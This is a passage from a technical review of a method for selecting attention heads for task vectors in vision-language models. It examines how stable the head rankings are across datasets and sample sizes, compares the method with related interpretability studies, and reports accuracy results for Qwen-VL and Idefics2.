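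Ma and colleagues report none of these controls for their choice of heads, so all these causes contribute to their scores. Their closest test to a control added examples from other domains on VizWiz. STV's accuracy fell by 0.7 points, to 57.6%, but they don't report whether the selected heads changed. Such a small drop is consistent with heads that respond mostly to length or format, but also with a method that tolerates a few bad examples.

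## Whether the same heads recur across sample sizes, datasets and models

If the activation delta measures a lasting property of a head, a new batch of questions should produce roughly the same ranking. Ma and colleagues examined this in a preliminary study with eight heat maps of the average delta, one for each combination of two models (Qwen-VL and Idefics2), two datasets (VizWiz and OK-VQA) and two sample sizes (100 and 500). Each map is a grid of layers and heads, with black boxes around the locations they call context-sensitive.

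For a given model and dataset, they found the large deltas in consistent places at both sample sizes. These places "vary notably" between models and between datasets. They therefore claim only that each pairing of a model and a task has its own stable pattern.

The paper's abstract says that activation deltas "exhibit consistent structural patterns" but doesn't mention that the patterns differ between tasks, so someone who read only the abstract might expect each model to have one fixed set of context-sensitive heads. The abstract also describes the patterns as consistent "across query-context pairs", which suggests that the same heads respond from one question to the next, but averages can't establish that. For example, if each question strongly affected 64 heads drawn at random from a pool of 200, the average over many questions would highlight the same 200 heads every time, even though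 any two questions would have only about 20 heads in common.

### What the heat maps leave open

Ma and colleagues judged the maps by eye, and the main text of their paper doesn't report how many selected heads recur. Each map has 1,024 cells, so viewers tend to notice bright bands rather than single heads. Layers with long value vectors can produce large differences on any dataset, so a bright band could stay in place even if the ranking of the heads inside it changed.

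Two datasets are also few for a claim about tasks. Both consist of short-answer questions about photographs, and there are no maps for the three classification datasets in the main experiments. A wider range would help because the overlap in heads may depend on how similar two datasets are. *Head Pursuit* (2025), which ranks heads in LLaVA by a different score, reports substantial overlap between two datasets of digits and between two of satellite and aerial images.

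Even the difference between VizWiz and OK-VQA may come from the prompts rather than the task. Huang and colleagues told the model in every VizWiz question to study the examples carefully and to respond "unanswerable" where appropriate, but they added no instruction to the OK-VQA questions. If Ma and colleagues kept these prompts, which seems likely because they build on the same framework, the maps for the two datasets come from prompts that differ in wording as well as in task. An instruction to study the examples could plausibly change how heads respond to them. Running OK-VQA with a similar instruction would show how much of the difference the instruction explains.

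The comparison between models is harder to interpret because a head's index within its layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads within a layer of Qwen-VL, along with their parts of the output matrix, moves two cells on its map and leaves the model's output unchanged. Qwen-VL and Idefics2 both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so their maps have the same shape, but they contain different language models, and head 5 in layer 12 of one has no particular relation to head 5 in layer 12 of the other. The two models' lists of context-sensitive heads should therefore differ even if both process examples in the same way.

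Comparing depth makes more sense, for instance by counting the selected heads in each layer. But head labels can carry over between related models. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026), which uses a different score, pairs of models built on the same language model had the same top three heads.

### Why samples of 100 and 500 should agree

The agreement between sample sizes is mostly expected statistically. If a head's delta length has standard deviation σ across questions, its average over T independent questions has a standard error of σ/√T, which is its typical distance from the average over unlimited questions. Going from 100 questions to 500 divides this error by √5, or about 2.2. The ranking becomes stable once the errors are small compared with the gaps between the heads' averages.

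Suppose two heads have scores near 1 and σ is 0.3 for both. With 100 questions, each score has an error of 0.03, and the difference between them has an error of about 0.04. The chance of ranking the two heads in the wrong order depends on the true gap:

| True gap between the heads | Wrong order, 100 questions | Wrong order, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Under 1% | Almost never |
| 0.02 | 32% | 15% |

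These figures hold only if the two heads' errors are independent. The errors come from the same questions, so they may rise and fall together, which would make the order more reliable. In either case, heads well above the cut-off stay on the list, while heads near 64th place move on and off it. How many heads move depends on how close together the scores are near the cut-off, which Ma and colleagues don't report.

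They also don't say whether the 500 samples include the 100. If they do, a fifth of the larger average comes from the same questions, and the two maps will look somewhat more alike than maps from separate samples. The typical difference between a head's two scores is σ√(1/100 + 1/500), or 0.110σ, with separate samples. If the 500 include the 100, it is σ√(1/100 − 1/500), or 0.089σ, a little under a fifth smaller.

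Nesting matters more when researchers compare head lists from growing subsets with the list from the final sample. If the subsets are drawn from that sample, their lists must eventually match the final one, because the last subset is the whole sample.

Separate samples would be easy to draw from either OK-VQA or VizWiz. A sample of 500 questions with four examples each uses at most 2,500 items, so two samples need at most 5,000. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) lists 9,009 training questions for OK-VQA and 20,523 for VizWiz.

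Even with separate samples, a stable ranking would show only that the activation delta had been measured precisely, not that a head with a large delta has learned anything from the examples. Almost any score averaged over questions becomes stable as the sample grows. A ranking of heads by the length of their output vectors in the query-only run would also become stable, though that run contains no examples. So would a ranking by how much each head changes when unrelated text is placed before the question, if some heads change much more than others.

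### Measuring overlap and correcting for chance

The simplest measure of agreement between two lists of K heads is the overlap, o/K, where o is the number of heads they share. The Jaccard index divides o by the number of heads on at least one list, which gives o/(2K − o). It is lower than the overlap unless the lists are identical or have nothing in common. With K = 64, two lists that share 32 heads have an overlap of 0.5 and a Jaccard index of 0.33.

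Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. Two sets of 64 heads drawn at random from 1,024 would share 64 × 64/1,024 = 4 heads on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.03. They would share more than eight heads less than 2% of the time.

Chance overlap is much higher if both lists fall within the same part of the model. Suppose the large deltas all lie in the same eight of the 32 layers, so both sets of 64 come from the same 256 heads. The expected number in common rises to 64 × 64/256 = 16, and the Jaccard index to about 0.14. A researcher who expected four would take 16 as strong evidence that particular heads recur, although it is evidence only that the large deltas recur in the same layers.

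This can also be worked out layer by layer. If one list has aₗ heads in layer l and the other has bₗ, the expected overlap is

e = Σₗ aₗbₗ/32

where 32 is the number of heads per layer. Two lists that each take eight heads from the same eight layers have an expected 8 × 8/32 = 2 in common per layer, or 16 in total. If only four of their layers coincide, e falls to 8. This is the average overlap between two sets of layer-matched random heads.

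We can then rescale the result as (o − e)/(K − e), which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical lists:

| Heads in common, out of 64 | Overlap | Jaccard index | Rescaled, e = 4 | Rescaled, e = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 0.03 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 16 | 25% | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 32 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 48 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The choice of e depends on whether the comparison should count recurring layers as well as recurring heads. Using e = 4 counts both, while the layer-by-layer value counts only the heads. The stricter layer-by-layer value may well matter for visual tasks, since *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) reports that important heads for four tasks cluster in shared middle layers, along with some differences in depth between tasks.

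The overlap also depends on K. With K = 300, the number Ma and colleagues used in one experiment, two random sets share about 88 heads, or 29%. Real overlaps can rise or fall as K grows. For one pair of text collections in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), overlap was 33% for lists of about three to eight heads and over 80% for lists of 40 or more. In *MultAttnAttrib* (2026), the Jaccard index between text heads and image heads rose with K under one score and fell under another. Plotting the overlap for many values of K is therefore more informative than reporting it for one.

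A rank correlation such as Spearman's doesn't require choosing K, because it compares the order of all 1,024 heads. However, if the method selects 64 heads, the correlation mostly reflects the order of the other 960. It can also be high just because some layers have larger deltas than others on every dataset. Computing it within each layer and averaging the results removes that effect.

### Finding the ceiling

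Sampling error limits how closely the head rankings from two datasets can agree. To estimate this limit, a researcher can split one dataset's questions into two halves, give each half its own in-context examples, and rank the heads separately on each. The number of top-ranked heads that the two halves share is a reasonable ceiling for comparisons between datasets, provided that those comparisons use as many questions per dataset as each half contains.

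Suppose VizWiz and OK-VQA share 32 of 64 heads. If each dataset is split in half and its two halves share 60, the datasets do differ in which heads respond. If the halves share only 36, most of the apparent difference between the datasets is noise. The heat maps don't show which case holds, so the claim that sensitive locations vary between tasks and the claim that they are stable within a task both need this check.

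Publishing the lists of heads would let others run such comparisons. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) names the heads that a different method chose in three runs on randomly ordered evidence. The Jaccard indices for the three pairs of runs are 6/9, 5/9 and 6/7.

### Repeated searches with MTV

Ma and colleagues contrast their stable maps with MTV's search, which they say returns inconsistent locations when repeated. They don't report how many times they ran it or how much the results overlapped. STV has an advantage in this comparison because its ranking involves no random choices once the questions and examples are fixed, while MTV's search is random at several points, including the final draw.

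That last draw alone can make the final sets differ a lot. If two searches both learn a probability of 0.9 for each of 50 heads, 0.1 for each of 200 others, and zero for the rest, each final set will contain 65 heads on average (45 from the first group and 20 from the second). The two sets will share about 42.5 of them, or 65%. Comparing the learned probabilities, or the heads with the highest ones, would be fairer to MTV than comparing the final sets.

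MTV's accuracy seems to be steadier than its choice of heads. Huang and colleagues ran Qwen-VL on VizWiz with five random seeds to test the effect of example order. With four examples per prompt and 100 prompts, MTV averaged 45.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which stayed below one point in the three other settings. They don't report which heads each seed selected, but if the sets of heads varied as Ma and colleagues describe, many different sets must work about equally well.

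### Using one dataset's heads on another

Huang and colleagues also tested whether heads chosen for one dataset work on another. They ran MTV's search for VILA-1.5-8B on VizWiz and kept the resulting heads for OK-VQA. They recomputed the mean vectors from OK-VQA examples, so only the locations came from VizWiz. The accuracies on OK-VQA were:

| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 32.8% |
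| Four examples in the prompt | 35.6% |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 36.5% |
| MTV with heads chosen on VizWiz | 38.3% |
| MTV with heads chosen on OK-VQA | 40.6% |

With the borrowed heads, MTV gained 5.5 points, about 70% of the 7.8 points it gained with its own heads. Huang and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to find a model's heads only once and could then reuse them for many similar tasks.

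The experiment has no control with random heads, so it is hard to say how much the borrowed locations contributed. The mean vectors came from OK-VQA and might also have improved accuracy at many other locations. Testing the same vectors at random heads from the same layers would show how much of the 5.5 points depends on the VizWiz heads.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on classification. The same model scored 89.9% on CUB with heads chosen on Flowers and 89.7% with heads chosen on CUB. This is weaker evidence of transfer because the model already scored 88.4% without MTV, which left little to gain from any choice of heads.

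Ngong and colleagues also reused heads across datasets in a later version of MTV, which adds noise to the mean vectors to protect the privacy of the people in the examples. According to their appendix, they chose the heads for VizWiz using VQA v2, another dataset of visual questions. Qwen-VL scored 50.4% on VizWiz, compared with 54.6% for ordinary MTV and about 35% with no examples. Idefics2 scored 59.0%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary MTV. The same approach failed with Idefics2 on two medical datasets, where each used heads chosen on the other. The method also limits the size of the activations, so these results don't isolate the effect of using heads chosen on another dataset.

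### How different lists can work equally well

These results are compatible with the heat maps, in which context-sensitive locations vary notably between VizWiz and OK-VQA. The two findings concern different models and different ways of choosing heads. Even within one model, heads chosen for one dataset could help with the other despite this variation.

A model may have more suitable heads than a list has places. Suppose 100 heads can each pass on the information in a task vector and any 64 of them are enough. Two lists could then share as few as 28 heads and perform equally well. Two random selections would share about 41. Ranking by activation delta might pick different heads from this group on VizWiz and OK-VQA because the examples differ in length or format, with no effect on how well either list works.

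The lists could also share a few heads that account for most of the effect. The overlap would still look low because it counts every head equally, regardless of how much each one matters.

Very different ways of choosing heads can give similar results in text-only models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) compared two ways of choosing heads for function vectors. One tested each head's causal effect on the answer, and the other measured how far the head's output departed from what its average attention would predict. The resulting vectors gave comparable accuracy, but this doesn't show that different lists of heads can be equally useful unless the two methods chose different heads.

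Ma and colleagues don't report whether STV works on one dataset with heads selected on another. One could test this by inserting OK-VQA's vectors at the heads with the largest deltas on VizWiz, at those with the largest deltas on OK-VQA, and at layer-matched random heads. If both selected lists gave the same accuracy and beat the random heads, the differences between the heat maps would have little practical importance. Reusing a list would save little time, since STV finds its heads in 88 seconds, but the test would show whether heads need to be selected separately for each task.

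## How stable other rankings of attention heads are

Ma and colleagues don't count how many context-sensitive heads recur across datasets. Other researchers have made such counts, or drawn comparable maps, for heads ranked in other ways. These rankings don't measure quite the same thing as the activation delta, so the results apply only in part. They still give a sense of how much a list of heads can shift when the images, prompt wording or token position changes.

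### Heads that attend to part of an image

The most careful overlap counts are in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* by Md Abdul Kadir and Daniel Sonntag. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six pictures, asked about one picture in each strip, and recorded how much attention each head sent to that picture. After 400 strips, they kept the 100 heads with the highest averages, about 9% of the model's heads.

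Unlike the activation delta, this score comes from a single run with no in-context examples. It also uses only attention weights, so a head that attends to a picture can score high even if the picture's value vectors are too short to change the head's output much.

Kadir and Sonntag made 12 lists of heads by combining three choices:

- The question identifies a picture by its position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or by its content ("Find the truck.").
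- The attention comes from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question, or from the tokens of the model's answer.
- The strips contain comic panels or photographs.

They took these options from two earlier studies, one of "gaze heads" and one of visual retrieval heads. The 12 recipes include those used in the two studies.

Lists from two random halves of the same strips shared 96 to 99 of their 100 heads, so sampling noise was small. Switching between comics and photographs left a median of 84 heads in common. Changing the type of question left 55, and changing the token position left 49, whereas two random lists would share about nine.

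The medians hide an interaction between the choices:

| What differs between the two lists | Heads in common, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Comics or photographs | 78 to 91 |
| Type of question, attention from the question's tokens | 73 and 79 |
| Type of question, attention from the last token | 35 and 37 |
| Question's tokens or answer tokens | 70 and 79 |
| Last token or answer tokens | 51 and 51 |
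| Last token or question's tokens | 36 to 47 |

Most of the instability involves the last token. Rewording the question replaces about a quarter of the list when the attention comes from the question's tokens, but nearly two thirds when it comes from the last token. A plausible reason is that the model uses the last token mainly to start the answer, and the two questions require different kinds of answer.

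Kadir and Sonntag also used unrelated pictures to list the 100 heads that attend most to images in general. That list shared 38 to 48 heads with the four question-token lists, even though it was made without using the question. The last-token lists shared no more with them, at 36 to 47 heads (bottom row).

Shorter lists changed even more. On the same photographs, the gaze-head recipe, which asks about position and reads attention from the last token, recovered 19 of the 20 heads it had found on comics. Reading attention from the question's tokens instead recovered seven of the 20, and asking about content instead of position recovered five. There is no noise estimate for lists of 20, but noise is unlikely to explain the gap between 19 and seven.

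Token position changed the lists more than anything else Kadir and Sonntag varied, so it is a more serious problem that Ma and colleagues don't specify which token they use. Anyone trying to reproduce the context-sensitive heads with a different token might get a substantially different list.

### Masking and steering the selected heads

Kadir and Sonntag then tested whether the model needs these heads. They showed it an ImageNet photograph with four lettered names for the object and blocked the selected heads' attention to the image. Without blocking, the probability of the correct letter was 0.995. Their necessity score is the drop in this probability caused by blocking, minus the drop for a photograph that shows none of the four options. The second drop averaged close to zero, so on average the score nearly equals the first drop.

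| Question used to find the heads | Attention from | Necessity, comics | Necessity, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last token | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Position | Question | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Position | Answer | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| Content | Last token | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Content | Question | 0.116 | 0.126 |
| Content | Answer | 0.030 | 0.010 |

For each list, they drew 20 layer-matched random sets, whose average scores were all within 0.004 of zero. The four question-token lists beat all 20 of their random sets, and no last-token list did. But with only 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is too large to remain significant after correcting for 12 comparisons. So they drew 250 random sets for each of the two strongest lists. Both lists beat all 250, by 17 to 19 standard deviations.

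Two further controls make this result convincing. Heads that attend heavily to images in general scored −0.002, so attending heavily to images isn't enough to make a head necessary. Kadir and Sonntag also tested sets that might cause general damage, such as attention-sink heads, whole layers and 400 random heads, and none scored above 0.025.

They also blocked the heads' attention to the image at only some token positions. Blocking it at the question and the answer options gave a score of 0.140, slightly more than blocking it everywhere. Blocking it at the last token alone gave a score of zero. In this task, information evidently moves from the image to the question's tokens, and then from those tokens to the last one. An activation delta at the last token would reflect the first step only through changes carried over from earlier tokens, if at all.

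A second test used grids of four photographs and compared hiding the relevant photograph from the selected heads with hiding one of the others. Heads selected using question or answer tokens produced 25 to 53% of the largest possible effect, while those selected using the last token produced at most 1%.

The steering results were very different. Kadir and Sonntag forced the selected heads to attend to one photograph in a grid of four by adding 10,000 to its attention scores and subtracting 10,000 from those of the rest of the image. Their steering score is the probability of the correct answer when they steer toward the right photograph, minus the probability when they steer toward a wrong one. No list scored significantly higher than its layer-matched random sets. The most necessary list scored 0.148, and its random sets averaged 0.147.

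Single random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, even though the sets for any one list had the same number of heads in each layer. Comparing a chosen set with one random set could therefore give almost any result. On 11 other tasks, one random set of 20 heads had 73% of the effect of the gaze heads.

The steering strength may be the cause. In a pilot with a strength of 3 instead of 10,000, the two most necessary lists scored 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. Both lists beat all five random sets drawn for them. Five sets are too few to be conclusive, but the gap is large, and an extreme intervention could plausibly steer the model through almost any heads.

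The masking results partly hold for other models. On Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, the list from content questions and question tokens was again necessary, with lower scores of 0.054 and 0.029. A last-token list was also weakly necessary on Qwen2-VL-7B, with a score of 0.024. In five more models, all 25 lists from question or answer tokens scored higher than their single random set, and last-token lists scored 0.024 or less in every model except Qwen3.5-9B, where the score was 0.223.

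However, 100 heads is a larger share of the total in some models than in others. In one comparison, a random set of 100 heads shared 76 with the gaze-head list, which implies that both were drawn from only about 130 heads. If that model is Qwen3.5-9B, its last-token list contained most of its heads, which would explain the exception.

### Heads that recognise a task and heads that learn its mapping

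The image-attention score does not measure how heads respond to in-context examples. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) ranked heads on prompts that do contain examples, though in text-only models. They distinguish task recognition, where a model uses the examples to work out which answers are possible (such as "positive" and "negative"), from task learning, where it uses them to work out which inputs go with which answer.

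Each word in a model's vocabulary has an unembedding vector, and the model scores a word by taking the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state. Let a be what a head adds to the last token's hidden state, and let P project a vector onto the space spanned by the unembedding vectors of the possible labels. The two scores are

R = ‖Pa‖

L = average of a·(u − u′) over the wrong labels, divided by ‖Pa‖

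where u belongs to the correct label and u′ to a wrong one. R is large if the head's output lies largely along the label words, whichever of them it favours. L is large if the part of the output that lies along the label words favours the correct one.

Suppose two labels have unembedding vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the first is correct. A head that adds (3, 3, 4) has R = √18, or about 4.2, and L = 0, because it supports both labels equally. A head that adds (0.1, 0, 5) has R = 0.1 and L = 1, so it gets a high learning score although it barely affects either label.

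Like the activation delta, both scores use the head's output, but they take it only from the run with examples. A head could therefore score high even if its output were the same in the query-only run. The learning score also requires the correct answer to the test question, which the delta does not use.

Yang and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama3-8B on seven text classification datasets, using 50 prompts with eight examples each, and kept the top 3%, or about 30 of 1,024 heads. They then compared the rankings for all 21 pairs of datasets. The rankings of task-recognition heads were more similar across datasets than those of task-learning heads, as measured by the Jaccard index of the top heads and by Kendall's and Spearman's rank correlations. Five other models showed the same pattern.

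The clearest numbers come from a further experiment with two tasks in one prompt. Given a country and an adjective, the model had to name the capital and then the adjective's opposite, so that "France, big" became "Paris, small". Comparing the heads for the two parts gave:

| | Jaccard index | Overlap | Spearman correlation, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-recognition heads | 0.34 | 51% | 0.84 |
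| Task-learning heads | 0.19 | 31% | 0.30 |

The overlap column can be calculated from the Jaccard index. Lists of 30 or 31 heads cannot produce the two Jaccard values to four digits, but lists of 51 or 102 heads can, so this comparison probably used the top 5% or 10% of heads. That raises the Jaccard index expected by chance from 0.015 to about 0.03 or 0.05, which is still far below either value.

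Depth could explain some of the agreement. In Llama3-8B, the top recognition heads lie at layer 26 of 32 on average, compared with layer 17 for the learning heads. If the recognition heads for both tasks all came from the same ten layers, chance would give a Jaccard index between 0.09 and 0.19, depending on the length of the lists. The observed 0.34 is above this range, but by less than it exceeds the usual chance level.

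The difference between the two kinds of head may also come partly from the formulas. R is a length, so heads with large outputs tend to score high on every dataset. L divides by a number that can be close to zero, which makes it noisier. Yang and colleagues don't compare two halves of the same dataset, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement among learning heads is noise. Two of their datasets, both about sentiment, also share the labels "positive" and "negative", and three share "true" and "false".

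An ablation test gives better evidence that recognition heads recur across datasets. In the three Llama models, removing the recognition heads found on the sentiment dataset SST-2 reduced accuracy to nearly zero on three other datasets. One of these has the same labels as SST-2, but the other two involve judging whether one statement follows from another. The effect was weaker on two more datasets and in the Qwen models.

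The two kinds of head also do different things when tested on their own datasets. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of the model's answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. After the learning heads were removed, the model still mostly gave valid labels, but its accuracy fell by about 30% because it had lost the ability to choose between them.

The activation delta probably favours recognition heads, because they attend more than other heads to the labels in the examples, and those labels are absent from the query-only run. Learning heads attend mostly to the question, which appears in both runs. If recognition heads dominate the context-sensitive list, much of it should recur across datasets, yet Ma and colleagues observed that the sensitive locations vary notably between VizWiz and OK-VQA. However, open questions about photographs have no fixed set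 of labels, so the distinction between recognition and learning heads may be less sharp there.

### Four tasks on the same images

Most comparisons between tasks also change the images. *From Heads to Neurons* avoids this by using the same 12,000 COCO photographs for four tasks: answering a question (VQA), transcribing text (OCR), writing a caption, and judging whether a caption fits the image (retrieval). Only the prompt changes, apart from a blue box that marks the text for OCR. The experiments use two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

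The score measures how much the model depends on each head. It is the drop in performance, averaged over the 7,000 photographs set aside for this step, when the head's output is replaced with the average output of the other heads in its layer. Unlike the delta, it uses the correct answers and no in-context examples, and it counts a change in a head's output only if the change affects performance.

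In both models, a few heads account for most of the effect. Masking the top-ranked heads together lowered performance steeply at first, but the decline levelled off after 26 to 30 heads in LLaVA and 23 to 25 in Qwen. For all four tasks, the important heads are densest in the middle layers. Retrieval also relies on earlier layers, while OCR and captioning rely more on later ones. The heads for VQA are spread more evenly across the layers.

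Since the photographs are the same, these differences in depth must come from the tasks, but the tasks differ in their output as well as in the skill they require. Captioning produces a whole sentence, which is scored by its word sequences, while retrieval uses only the probability of "Yes". A late-layer head that helps write fluent text would matter for captions and hardly at all for retrieval, even if both tasks used the image in the same way.

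The maps show shared layers, which is weaker evidence than shared heads. *From Heads to Neurons* counts overlap only for neurons, the single units inside the feed-forward blocks. Most of the important neurons served just one task, but masking some of the shared ones greatly reduced accuracy. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking the neurons common to VQA and retrieval lowered VQA accuracy by 26%, compared with 15% for neurons specific to VQA and only 4% for neurons common to all four tasks. The comparison is rough because the groups differ in size, but it suggests that pairs of tasks can share important components that the other tasks don't use.

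Changing the images can evidently also change which components matter, if the change removes something the task was using. For captions, the most damaging shared group of neurons was at first the one shared with both VQA and OCR. When the visible text in the photographs was covered, it was the group shared with VQA alone.

### Eight cognitive functions

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) divided visual reasoning more finely in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*. They used GPT-4.1 to break 1,409 questions into 5,744 steps and labelled each step with one of eight functions. Three are mainly visual (seeing simple features, seeing objects and scenes, and recalling visual knowledge). The other five are understanding text, recalling facts, mathematics, inference and decision-making.

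Each head has a linear classifier for each function, trained to tell from the head's output whether the model was performing that function or another one. The classifier's accuracy is the head's score for that function. The head's output is averaged over the most informative words of the model's answer instead of being taken at the last prompt token. The method also compares different questions, instead of subtracting a run without examples from a run with examples on the same question.

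In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads reached an accuracy above 0.9 on any function. Correlations between the maps for different functions were generally low, while those between models were relatively high. Masking the top 10% of heads for a function usually impaired that function much more than masking random heads did. For simple visual features in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 30% of answers were still correct after the top heads were masked, compared with 83% after random masking.

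The scoring method is partly responsible for the low correlations between functions. Each classifier has to distinguish one function from the others, so a head that works the same way for all eight doesn't help it. Such a head would score low for every function, however much the model relied on it. The method can therefore find specialised heads but can barely detect a general-purpose core.

The high correlations between models are harder to interpret. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the correlations more likely reflect how many heads score high and at what depth. Each classifier also receives the layer's average output along with the head's own, which should make heads in the same layer score alike and strengthen any pattern by depth.

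Jiang and colleagues also report that 18% of the specialised heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B serve more than one function. Whether this is more than chance depends on how they defined a specialised head. If it is a head in the top 10% for some function, as in their masking tests, then eight random lists of that length would put 57% of all heads on at least one list and 19% on two or more. About a third of the listed heads would therefore serve several functions by chance, so 18% is less sharing than chance would produce. If a specialised head instead needs an accuracy above 0.9, the lists are much shorter and chance sharing is only a few percent, so 18% is well above chance.

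Their stability checks mostly varied details of the method in the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Retraining the classifiers from three random starting points gave correlations of 1 for all eight functions. This is expected from a simple linear classifier trained on the same data, and it doesn't show how the maps would change with new questions. Averaging over one, three or five words of the answer also made little difference. The maps changed noticeably when the prompt left out the main question or the earlier steps, even though the model had to answer the same step.

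### A shared core and what changes around it

Together these studies suggest that a model uses a core set of heads for many tasks, plus others that vary by task. In Qwen3-VL-8B, most of the heads that attend to the relevant picture are the same for comics and photographs. Task-recognition heads recur across quite different text tasks. The four tasks on COCO photographs share their middle layers, though that evidence is only for whole layers, not individual heads.

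Kadir and Sonntag tested whether the heads shared by two of their lists account for most of the effect by comparing them with the heads on only one list. For lists from question tokens, masking the shared heads had a measurable effect, while masking the rest didn't. But the shared groups were much larger, and masking equally small random subsets of them had no measurable effect either. The test therefore doesn't show whether the shared heads matter more individually.

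Prompt and token position often affect head rankings more than the choice of dataset does. The best evidence is the overlap counts for Qwen3-VL-8B, because each comparison changes one thing at a time and the counts include a noise estimate. The maps of cognitive functions also support this, since they change with the surrounding prompt. This strengthens the suspicion that the extra instruction in the VizWiz prompts explains part of the difference between Ma and colleagues' heat maps.

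The studies disagree about how large the shared core is. The maps of eight functions suggest that tasks mostly use separate heads, while the four-task maps emphasise what tasks share. Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the studies score heads. A classifier that separates one function from the rest ignores general-purpose heads, whereas replacing a head's output counts every head that the task needs. The activation delta falls between the two because it removes whatever a head does equally in both runs but keeps any general response to examples, including to their length or format. It should therefore find a fairly large group of shared heads, though not necessarily one related to the tasks.

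Their results also differ for heads chosen at the last token. Such heads were useless in most of the image-masking tests, but Yang and colleagues found that removing the heads they chose there ruined the model's answers. These results are compatible because masking blocks only a head's access to the image, while removing a head's output also removes what it takes from the text. The last token may be a good place to find heads that pick up the possible answers or their format, but not heads that extract information from an image.

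A small version of the 12-list design would show whether the same holds for the activation delta. It could cross VizWiz and OK-VQA with two instructions, using 200 questions per combination so that each list can be split into halves of 100. That would take 1,600 model runs, half as many as MTV's search. Recording the activations at both the last token and the question's tokens would add no runs.

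## What happens when vectors are inserted at the chosen heads

STV's ranking is useful in practice if inserting vectors at the chosen heads improves the model's answers. The ranking only supplies a list of heads. A second stage picks the vector for each head and, unlike the ranking, is trained using the correct answers.

### Choosing a vector for each head

The second stage works with activations that the heads produced while in-context examples were in the prompt:

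1. For each chosen head, collect its activations from many query-context runs.
2. Group them with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby vectors in the same cluster, and keep the average of each cluster, called its centre. Ma and colleagues use 16 clusters per head.
3. Give each head a probability for each of its 16 centres, and draw one centre per head.
4. Overwrite the activations of all the chosen heads with the drawn centres, run the model on a question with a known answer, and compute the loss.
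5. Make the drawn centres more likely if the loss was lower than usual, and less likely if it was higher.
6. After many rounds, keep the most probable centre at each head.

At inference, the model receives each new question without examples, and the same vectors, the centres from step 6, replace the outputs of the chosen heads every time.

Step 5 uses REINFORCE, the algorithm that MTV uses to choose heads. The reward r is minus the loss, and the algorithm adjusts the probabilities to minimize

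−Σₖ log pₖ(iₖ) · (r − r̄)/(σ + ε)

summed over all draws. Here iₖ is the centre drawn for head k and pₖ(iₖ) is its probability. The moving averages r̄ and σ track the mean and standard deviation of the reward, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose each of the 16 centres at a head starts with a probability of 6.25%, and one draw earns a reward one standard deviation above average. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of the drawn centre rises to about 6.9%. All the chosen heads share one reward, so this happens at every one of them, including those where the vector made no difference. With 64 heads there are 16⁶⁴, or about 10⁷⁷, possible combinations. Ma and colleagues criticize MTV's search because it chooses different heads when repeated, but they don't report whether their own search chooses the same centres each time.

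The paper also doesn't report how long the second stage takes. The 88 seconds it lists for finding locations probably exclude this stage, because they work out to about 0.44 seconds for each of the first stage's 200 runs, close to the 0.49 seconds reported for answering one question.

### Why a cluster centre might beat the mean

Ma and colleagues argue that MTV loses task-specific detail when it averages many activations into one vector, and that clusters limit this loss. But STV also ends up with one vector per head, and that vector loses more by one natural measure, average squared error. The mean of a head's activations with examples has the smallest average squared error of any fixed replacement. Any other vector's error is larger by its squared distance from the mean. In the earlier worked example, replacing head B's output with the mean gives an average squared error of 4. Replacing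 it with (2, 4), the head's output on the first question, gives a squared error of 0 on that question and 16 on the second, for an average of 8.

If cluster centres improve accuracy, a likely reason is that the second stage selects them for their effect on the answer, while the mean is used without any such selection. The improvement doesn't come from reproducing each head's usual response to examples more closely.

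Separate evidence suggests that, at least in VILA-1.5-8B, one recorded activation per head can work about as well as an average over many prompts. Huang and colleagues built MTV's vectors for that model from a single prompt with four examples instead of 100 such prompts. Accuracy on VizWiz was 57.4%, compared with 55.2% for the average of 100, and on OK-VQA it was 40.0%, compared with 40.6%.

### Accuracy on five datasets

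Ma and colleagues compared STV with MTV and with ordinary prompting on both models. These are their accuracies in percent, with the averages recomputed from the columns:

| | VizWiz | OK-VQA | DTD | Flowers | CUB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen-VL** | | | | | | |
| No examples | 35.2 | 57.8 | 55.1 | 55.2 | 56.5 | 52.0 |
| Four examples | 42.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 54.7 | 56.2 | 52.6 |
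| MTV | 45.6 | 60.5 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 68.1 |
| STV | 58.3 | 61.9 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 72.9 |
| **Idefics2** | | | | | | |
| No examples | 31.3 | 52.4 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 88.7 | 68.8 |
| Four examples | 40.8 | 51.5 | 89.1 | 84.3 | 87.3 | 70.6 |
| MTV | 52.5 | 53.0 | 89.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 | 73.6 |
| STV | 60.6 | 54.1 | 92.5 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 76.8 |

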